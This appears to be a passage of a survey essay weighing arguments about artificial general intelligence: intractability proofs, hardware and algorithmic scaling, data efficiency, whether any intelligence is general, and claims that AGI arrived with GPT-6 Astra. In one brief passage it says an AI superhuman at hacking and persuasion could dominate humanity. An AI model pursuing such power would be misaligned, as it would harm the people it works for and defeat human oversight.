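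Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and the behaviors people show in them. Each situation s is a string of n zeros and ones. Out of all possible behaviors B, a person might show those in the set B_s. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, for an algorithm A such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

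The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If there are four possible behaviors and people would show only one of them, guessing works 25% of the time, and A has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin can be tiny, and Ingenia only has to succeed with some small probability δ(n). Both have to stay above 1/nᵈ, for some fixed d, as situations become more complex. This task, called AI-by-Learning, looks much easier than building an AGI.

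They prove it intractable by comparing it with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, is promised that one of two cases holds, and must determine which. In the *perfect* case, some efficient program of limited size predicts y from x every time. In the *chance* case, no program of that size is right noticeably more often than a coin toss. A proof that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that the puzzle is intractable, on the standard assumption that a large family of difficult problems, the NP-hard ones, has no efficient solution.

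Now suppose somebody had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on the puzzle:

1. Give M the puzzle's samples, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behavior.
2. Test the algorithm that M produces on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best algorithm.
4. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

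M should find a program that does better than guessing in the perfect case, where a good one exists, but not in the chance case, where there is none to find. Every step is fast, so the procedure would quickly solve a puzzle that has no quick solution. This is a contradiction, so M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look impressive but that rigorous testing would show to be wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the same argument to language, reasoning and perception separately. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could efficiently make the pieces and fit them together, they could efficiently make the whole.

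### Hard problems with easy cases

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, bases his objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) on the fact that the puzzle's samples have nothing to do with people. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behavior, but in the proof, D is any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method could work very well on human behavior and fail on the puzzle, in which case step 1 doesn't work. If AI-by-Learning means learning from *any* such distribution, the proof holds, but it only shows that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

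Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "AGI" with "recognizing the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of labeled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling dark pictures from light ones by average brightness, which takes a line or two of code.

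An intractability proof usually concerns the *worst case*. It shows that no method quickly solves every problem of a certain kind, but not how hard any particular one is. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to letters meets every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A or B or not C". SAT is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method when no condition mentions more than two letters. "A or B" then means that if A is false, B must be true, so one can trace the consequences of each choice and check for a contradiction. Guerzhoy compares the theorem to calling one SAT problem hard because SAT is hard in general, without checking whether it is one of the easy ones.

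A learning problem is easy when the learner suits it. A learner that must identify poisonous mushrooms from ten yes-or-no facts about each one faces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. After it has seen 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ rules (nearly 17 million) still fit everything it has seen, and exactly half of those rules classify any given new combination as poisonous, so the data alone don't favor either answer. A learner can generalize only because it prefers some rules to others before it sees the data, a preference called its **inductive bias**. (The no free lunch theorem establishes the same point for all possible problems taken together.) The network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small filters across each picture, so what it learned about a dog's ear in one corner carried over to the other corners. That bias suits photographs but would be useless for random dots.

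Human behavior also has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A child learns to talk and act like the people around her from a limited number of examples, which is a good reason to think that some learner has a suitable inductive bias. Any head start that evolution gave her is itself an inductive bias, and the theorem doesn't show that engineers can't supply one.

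Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behavior that really is unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers people who carry out complicated algorithms. They mostly need pen and paper for this, and learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. No system could learn to predict the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key, but neither could another human, so this case hardly matters for general intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that AGI is feasible. He thinks a valid proof would need to define "human-like" mathematically and deal with inductive bias, neither of which is done in the theorem.

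The original paper comes closest to an answer when it emphasizes that D is efficiently sampleable, which excludes some very strange distributions. Guerzhoy replies that this doesn't exclude nearly enough. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it, also produces efficiently sampleable data. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which van Rooij and Guest published in a psychology journal in 2026, restates the result and warns that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. It cites the theorem as settled and doesn't respond to the objection.

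The argument has two further problems. First, the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it implies nothing about situations of any given size. Yet van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AIs fail even the low standard in the formula. If someone asks for a fifty-word reply, random guessing would practically never succeed, because nearly all strings of fifty words are gibberish. A chatbot that gave one sensible reply in a thousand would easily beat it. Second, under the formula, a machine gets credit for behaving like people, not for doing as well as they do. A chess program would get none for a brilliant move that no human would consider. So even a repaired theorem would apply only to machines that imitate people, and not to one that gets better by practicing against a proof checker.

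### Chips and diminishing returns

Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for getting large models to run on modest hardware, objects that people who predict AGI treat computation as an abstract idea. His argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) is based on the physics of chips, which have to move numbers from memory before they can do arithmetic on them. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed for arithmetic, but by his account the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. Memory already takes up almost all of a modern chip. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units, but they would sit idle because data couldn't reach them fast enough.

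Dettmers thinks graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that a designer can add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Precision went from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and it can't go much lower. He expected improvements in how chips are connected to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also considers the transformer, the design behind today's language models, close to physically optimal.

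Dettmers's economic argument is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". If ability rises by one step each time a developer multiplies computation by ten, a roughly steady budget pays for steady progress as long as chips keep improving exponentially. Once chips stop improving, each step costs ten times as much as the last. In late 2025 Dettmers therefore estimated that scaling could continue for one or perhaps two more years.

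A simple formula helps to see how much depends on the chips. If ability grows with the logarithm of useful computation, then

rate of progress ∝ g(spending) + g(hardware) + g(algorithms),

where each g is the logarithm of a yearly growth factor: more money, more computation per dollar, and more ability from the same computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates of about 1.3 times a year for hardware and 3 times a year for algorithms. Their logarithms are 0.26 and 1.10. With a constant budget, then, hardware would account for only about a fifth of progress, and if it stopped improving tomorrow, the rest could continue. It would take a halt in algorithms as well to produce the wall that Dettmers describes.

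He does predict one, since he thinks new ideas in a mature field are mostly refinements of old ones. This part of his argument applies to any method, not just to today's chips. But it is about how much each further improvement costs, and it doesn't show that the money will run out before machines reach the human level. His example of a field where only refinements remain is theoretical physics, but it advanced very far before its progress slowed.

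The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible at very low power. In an earlier forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers when he was a doctoral student, Dettmers argued that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation, because such a chip would overheat and be impossible to manufacture. Even if he was right, a machine can be much larger than a brain. A data center that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, so it can be far less efficient than a brain. A reader commenting on Dettmers's post pointed out that it leaves out analog chips, which some engineers hope will be far more efficient than digital ones.

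Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California San Diego and leads chip software at the AI company Together AI, published a reply called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running the finished models often uses less than 10%. Better software could use much of the unused capacity. Fu adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on old hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest chips, in clusters of 100,000 or more.

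Fu's figures are good evidence that the wall was farther off than Dettmers thought, but they don't refute his larger argument. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, but a one-off of the kind Dettmers has in mind. When they debated in January 2026, on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, they still disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI matters through useful applications that spread widely. John Hennessy, a pioneer of chip design, takes a more moderate position in his slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026). He estimates that AI's demand for computation grows fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs, and thinks that scaling existing models alone is unlikely to achieve AGI.

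The plateau hasn't come so far. Dettmers suggested in late 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark the end of meaningful improvement, but within a year a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the maintainers of the proof language Lean had certified the proof. Dettmers's own research also shows how much software can add. He took a small open model that solved practically none of the SWE-bench programming problems and found that it kept misspelling function names. Letting the surrounding software match approximate names raised its score to 7%, and closing the tags it left open raised it to 14%. Similar repairs raised it to 24% without a better chip, about level with the much larger GPT-4o at the time.

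### The cost of physical skills

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Dettmers thinks a true AGI must be able to do physical work, which he describes as the largest part of the economy. In his view, robots improve with data much as language models do, but there aren't a trillion examples of hands folding shirts to download. Collecting each example requires time and equipment, and the physical world has endless details. Companies have already automated many factories with specialized machines, and he thinks most of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating, such as unloading his dishwasher, which takes him two minutes.

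Physical skills will probably arrive later than mental ones, so anyone who requires them for AGI should expect a longer wait. The claim that the remaining tasks aren't worth much is less convincing. A reader of Dettmers's post asked about care for old people and people with dementia, which takes an enormous amount of human labor. And if a task isn't worth automating, nobody will pay for the robot, but that doesn't limit what a robot could learn.

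### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes to match an older model's performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this measure to AlexNet, the network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, a reduction of about 1.7 times per year. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved only 11-fold over the same period.

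Estimates of algorithmic progress are higher for later models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave a gain of about threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave about sixfold. The second paper used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, so it can compare models that never took the same test. If a sixfold yearly gain continued for three years, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost less than $500,000. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains.

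But the terms in the formula may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. Developers of the biggest models have gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers have gained far less. If computing power stopped growing, algorithmic progress might therefore slow too, and much of Dettmers's argument would still hold.

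*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case. Let T be training computation and A the quality of the algorithms. Instead of C = A·T, suppose ability is

C = min(A, T) · T.

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing. Better algorithms don't help until there is enough computation to use them. The same paper offers a more hopeful explanation of Gundlach's finding. Perhaps researchers developed algorithms that suit large scale because computation was growing, and would look for different ones if it stopped. Nobody knows which explanation is right, because computation hasn't stopped growing.

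Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* accepts that progress in software, chip technology and chip production will eventually level off, perhaps long before reaching physical limits. This would prevent AGI only if progress levelled off below the human level. A sixfold yearly gain makes it unlikely that algorithms were already nearly exhausted in 2025.

### Learning from a trillion words

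Children hear roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ words in their early years, while large language models often learn from 10¹² to 10¹³, or between ten thousand and a million times as many, according to *Baby Scale* (2026). Some people conclude that language models lack general intelligence and that scaling can't supply it. They define general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly, and argue that a bigger model trained on more data has only learned more things slowly.

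Children and language models differ in more than the quantity of language they learn from. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) found that children learn words faster as they hear more language, while language models don't speed up, even when trained on speech to children. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found that small models trained on 100 million words or fewer, roughly what a child receives, don't consistently reach the human level on any test of grammar, although they do much of their learning in the first 10 million.

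The comparison is rough. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) cautions that a child also sees, touches and replies, while a model gets only text from the web. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports the psychologist Andrew Lampinen's view that internet text also lacks the variety of what children learn from. A model's trillions of words also teach it more than how to talk, since they include tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages that the child will never know.

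Algorithmic progress doesn't clearly close the gap, because the sixfold estimate is for computation, not data. Training computation is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of words it is trained on, so a saving can come from training a smaller model on just as many words.

How much slow learning matters depends on the definition of AGI. It matters a great deal under Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Under a definition based on which tasks a system can do, slow learning is mainly an expense. Developers pay it only once, because every copy of a model has what the original learned, whereas human doctors each have to go through medical school. A trained model can also often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, much faster than it learned anything in training.

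Slow learning is a bigger obstacle where the examples don't exist, as with a new disease or a job in which it takes ten years to find out whether a decision was right. More computation can't make up for slow learning in these cases. But this is a limit of today's training methods. Children learn language from a hundred million words, so some way of doing it exists. The data gap is a reason to look for that method, and isn't a reason to think no machine could use it.

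## The view that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun thinks humans don't have general intelligence, though people who argue about whether a machine could have it usually assume that humans do. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. If he is right, the question of when someone will build AGI has no answer, because no such thing can exist.

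### Whether people are general

LeCun and three co-authors argue that no intelligence is general in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine tasks beyond them. Evolution made humans good at surviving in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess proved much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that aren't particularly difficult to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

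Generality is about breadth, and the chess example only compares skill at one task. Someone who loses to a chess program can still learn to drive, cook and keep accounts, which the program can't.

In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes a better example of LeCun's. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them in a baby and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, the signals would contain as much information as before. But LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighboring fibers carrying signals from neighboring points. Nobody has tried this, but he is probably right. A computer could unscramble the picture by working out which fibers tend to change together. So there are learnable tasks that people can't learn. But a machine that can learn them is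 more general than a person in that respect, so the example is weak support for calling generality an illusion.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he argued that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, so it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

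Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time and memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that the appeal to Turing machines doesn't establish much. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory and the right program could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it intelligent. The 747 is a better argument. People didn't evolve to design aircraft, so the abilities they inherited must work well beyond the tasks that shaped them. LeCun himself seems to value this most. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he locates intelligence in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge.

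Most definitions of AGI don't depend on whether this view is right, since a machine could match people even if people are specialized. Similarly, a "universal" travel adapter is useful because it fits the sockets of most countries, even though it doesn't fit every socket anyone could design.

In a talk covered by Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun said he hated the term AGI and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", but he thought machines could reach the human level. He and his co-authors propose an even more ambitious goal, **superhuman adaptable intelligence**, which is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills, which is similar to Chollet's definition.

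They say a goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they reject existing definitions because each fails at least one of these requirements. OpenAI's, for example, would require testing a system against an ever-growing list of jobs. But the goal they propose instead covers every task that humans can do, so checking whether a system meets it would require a list at least as long. They also leave open how to decide which other tasks are useful.

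They anticipate the objection that this dispute is only about words. They answer that a mistaken idea of generality leads researchers to imitate people, when specialized systems could do much better. They expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialized system, unless it develops specialized parts of its own. With this exception they concede most of the argument, since one system with many specialized parts could still do everything. Levent Alpöge also found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude, which is a general-purpose language model, not one specialized for algebra.

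Yampolskiy also thinks that humans aren't general, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test, because narrow AI systems can already estimate what someone looks like from a recording of their voice, extract a password from the sound of typing, and predict whether someone smokes from a picture of their retina. He therefore reserves "AGI" for a machine that can learn everything learnable, which makes it the same as superintelligence. He says a sudden jump to superintelligence then follows "from definitions". But a definition can't determine how fast anything happens. Machines could still pass the human level in 2030 and reach Yampolskiy's AGI decades later, if ever.

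### The no free lunch theorem

LeCun's side also relies on the **no free lunch theorem**, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for optimization in 1997. Suppose a learner is given the correct labels of some points and has to guess the rest. All learners do equally well on the unlabeled points when their results are averaged over every possible labeling, with each counted equally. If the labels are "yes" and "no", every learner is right half the time on average.

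The theorem is easy to check with three points, a, b and c. The learner sees the labels of a and b and guesses the label of c. This table follows a learner that copies the label of b, and each row covers two of the 2³ = 8 possible labelings.

| Label of a | Label of b | Guess for c | True label of c | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes or no | 1 of 2 |
| yes | no | no | yes or no | 1 of 2 |
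| no | yes | yes | yes or no | 1 of 2 |
| no | no | no | yes or no | 1 of 2 |

The learner can't distinguish the two labelings in each row, so it makes the same guess for both and is right about exactly one, which gives it four right out of eight. A learner that always guesses the opposite of b also gets four, as does every other fixed method. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because if the learner says "yes" with probability q, its chances of being right in the two cases are q and 1 − q, which average ½.

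So no person or machine can beat chance on average across all conceivable problems. But the theorem's average consists almost entirely of problems with hardly any pattern to learn. A hundred points have 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings, and fewer than 2⁵⁰ of them, less than one in a million billion, have a description shorter than 50 bits.

In real problems, some patterns of labels are more likely than others. Suppose the points are three days in a row and the labels say whether it rained. If the weather stays the same from one day to the next 70% of the time, the learner that copies b is right 70% of the time, and the one that guesses the opposite is right 30% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it gives equal weight to imaginary worlds in which the weather usually changes.

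Chollet makes this reply in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. The laws of physics make our universe a specialized environment, so its problems aren't an even sample of all possible ones. Yampolskiy also quotes work by Max Tegmark and colleagues on why neural networks suit these problems. Their reasons are that nature has symmetries, things mostly affect what is near them, and fairly simple equations describe a great deal.

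Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy would have practically nothing for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many. This would be true if the tasks had nothing in common, but one skill can serve several tasks, as arithmetic does in bookkeeping and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete.

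Yampolskiy makes the opposite mistake when he claims that an AI containing many algorithms would escape the theorem by choosing among them. The rule for choosing is part of the learner, so the theorem applies to the algorithms and the rule together. In the three-point example, a learner that can choose between copying b and contradicting it is still right half the time.

### Universal intelligence

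Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found a way around the theorem in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and, as Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, explains, they gave simpler environments more weight. Their formula for **universal intelligence** is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(π, e), summing over all computable environments e.

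Here π is the agent, and V(π, e) is the total reward it can expect in environment e, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

These weights favor learners that look for simple patterns. Suppose a learner has seen "yes" for both a and b, and the shortest program for "yes, yes, yes" has 3 bits while the shortest for "yes, yes, no" has 5. The two sequences then have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so a learner that guesses "yes" for c is right in four-fifths of the cases by weight.

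This solution has three problems. Nobody can calculate K in general, because finding the shortest program requires knowing which candidates eventually stop, which is the halting problem. The lengths also depend on the programming language. If a change of language adds 30 bits to an environment's program, it divides the environment's weight by about a billion, so someone could raise a favored agent's score by choosing a suitable language. And simple environments aren't necessarily important ones. A program that simulated a hospital would be very long, so running the hospital well would add almost nothing to an agent's score, while mastering a few trivial games could add a lot.

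Legg and Hutter acknowledged practical obstacles to using their definition as a test. Goldfeder and colleagues call it infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. That isn't quite fair, since the formula ranks agents without setting a passing score, and one agent can score higher than another without doing well everywhere. But without a passing score, the formula doesn't define when a machine becomes an AGI.

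### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that nobody can say whether a system is AGI without first saying which tasks count and how often each comes up. He writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is the set of tasks, μ is the probability of each task, Π is the scoring method, and B is the budget of computation, memory, time and other resources. The system must meet nine requirements, including breadth, quick adaptation, robustness and well-judged confidence.

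Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 20% of physical ones, and breadth requires success at 80% of all tasks. If nine tasks in ten are office tasks, the system succeeds at 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5% and passes, but if only half are, it succeeds at 57.5% and fails. The measure G(L) introduced earlier also treats generality as a share of tasks, so it has no definite value until someone decides how much each task counts.

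Majumdar proves that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the mix of tasks, by comparing a mix that contains only a task the system does well with one that contains only a task it does badly. This is correct but hardly surprising. He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make a system stop counting as AGI. His proof adds a task that the system fails. If the breadth requirement allows 5% failures, that task has to make up about 5% of the mix for a system that almost never fails, and less for one already close to the limit. Another of his theorems says that a system isn't robust if some disturbance makes it do worse on any portion of the tasks, however small. The proof works only if the requirement allows no exceptions. If it allows 5%, a system can still be robust when a disturbance affects 1% of tasks.

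Majumdar then argues that no program can decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. He uses Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to nearly every question about what programs do. But the theorem depends on programs that might run forever, and Majumdar's systems have fixed budgets. If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner can test the system on all of them. Where the theorem does apply, it rules out only a method that works for every system, so a convincing test of a particular system may still exist.

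He concludes that predicting a date for AGI without specifying the tasks is a "category error". But a date makes sense once the forecaster has specified them. Similarly, a car's fuel economy depends on how much of the driving is in the city, so regulators publish a standard mix of city and highway driving.

Another of Majumdar's results leaves room for an exception. He proves that a system's lowest average score across all possible mixes of a finite set of tasks equals its score on its worst task. A system that is good enough at every task will therefore pass the test for average performance under any mix. The mix matters so much today because AI systems do better at some tasks than others.

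### AGI as a research goal

Other critics think AGI is a bad goal even if it can be defined. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. People may use the same word for different goals without noticing that they disagree. Developers may take on "generality debt" when calling a tool general lets them put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. Money or luck may also decide what researchers work on. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems, and a field that concentrates on one approach may be repeating that mistake. The paper also criticizes universal intelligence, because deciding which abilities count as intelligent depends partly on values.

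The paper recommends many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. In response to the objection that researchers only need a better definition of AGI, it accepts that one might avoid the traps. But people want AGI as a goal mainly because it would unite the field, and the paper argues that a field with many goals is more valuable. It is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the goal of AGI in particular. For example, researchers who work on narrow systems also chase high scores on flawed tests.

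Hanna and Bender, in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), think that the vagueness of the term "AGI" benefits the people who promote it. Promises of AGI attract private and public money and excuse the neglect of present problems. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said not to worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, complained in an October 2026 interview (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*) that "AI" was no longer enough for the industry, so it moved on to "AGI" and then to "superintelligence". He called superintelligence a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one.

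These are good reasons to ask who benefits from a prediction, but people can also profit from true claims, as vaccine makers do when they say vaccines work. Hanna and Bender give less reason to think the technology itself is a myth. They describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, but those words can be a contract, a diagnosis or a proof.

A vague word can also refer to something real. Epidemiologists may disagree about how far a disease has to spread to count as a pandemic, but Covid was certainly one. In the forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a commenter points out that LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass human intelligence "in all domains where humans are intelligent", which most people would call AGI. Another replies that this doesn't justify the word "general". They can both be right, since they agree about what the machines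 will do.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for the idea of a single threshold. People who disagree about which tasks count can watch the same progress and date AGI's arrival ten years apart. LeCun goes further. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. That conclusion doesn't follow from the claim that all intelligence is specialized. As Yampolskiy points out, an AI only has to surpass people in a few strategic domains to be dangerous, and it could be superhuman at hacking and persuasion while remaining very bad at ordinary tasks such as laundry.

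## The view that AGI has already arrived

Some people think AGI has already arrived. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important part of AGI, its generality. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its operators could program it in ways that earlier machines didn't allow. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected later generations to regard the 2023 models as the first examples of AGI, despite the models' invented citations and arithmetic mistakes.

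### Generality through language

Earlier AI programs did only what engineers had prepared them for. Deep Blue played chess, and MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections. A language model can attempt a task that nobody trained it on, working from a description or a few examples in the prompt, an ability researchers call **in-context learning**. For example, a user could ask it for "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider this breadth a real threshold between narrow and general AI, though they think performance improves gradually after that.

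Agüera y Arcas has since explained why a system that learns only to predict the next word should become general. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can then take on the others. To predict how a sentence about a dropped glass will end, a model has to know something about glass, and to predict the last line of a proof, it helps to follow the mathematics. Musser points out that human brains don't work this way, since people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can often still do math, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, and that they can call on other programs for tasks they do poorly.

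The evidence for this idea is mixed. Some months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its fluent model GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Ordinary people can solve all of the games. Later models did far better, so language may have been the foundation, but GPT-5.5's score shows that mastering it wasn't enough.

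The 2023 claim also depends on a low standard of performance. That year, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT only "Emerging", the level below "Competent". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig the following week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He saw their essay as another premature announcement in a field where Marvin Minsky had apparently once expected to solve computer vision in a summer.

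### The *Nature* comment and its critics

Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made the claim again in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does by reasonable standards, as long as people compare it fairly with humans and don't insist that intelligence look human. They wrote that we are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They began with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation, and argued that today's systems would have satisfied him.

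A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that proponents of this view treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. The difference matters because a system could be intelligent across many subjects without outperforming people at most paid work, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

The fullest reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that people who say it has arrived have replaced this with high scores on tests. Tests are easy to game. For example, the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by using conversational tricks on gullible judges.

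Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that similar behavior can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers.

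Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answered this kind of objection in 2023. They distinguished the claim that a certain design won't work, which experiments can settle, from the claim that a system doesn't count as intelligent unless it has a certain design. They rejected the second claim because if a system passes a test without being intelligent, the test needs improving. The news study fits their view rather well, since unwarranted confidence is a behavior that a better test could catch. The pigeons would also fail if they were given a different kind of task.

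The reply also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how widely firms use AI as well as on what AI can do. It dismisses AI solutions to open mathematical problems as fast searches through existing techniques. That fairly described some early results, but it is much harder to defend after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

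### Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Greg Brockman said OpenAI had once imagined a moment that everybody would recognize as the arrival of AGI, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He expected that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. At the launch briefing, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

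Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and noted that OpenAI had trained it on 100,000 Nvidia chips. He had deleted an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang did, and so did Brockman. Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) shows that Huang had made the same announcement five months earlier, before Astra existed.

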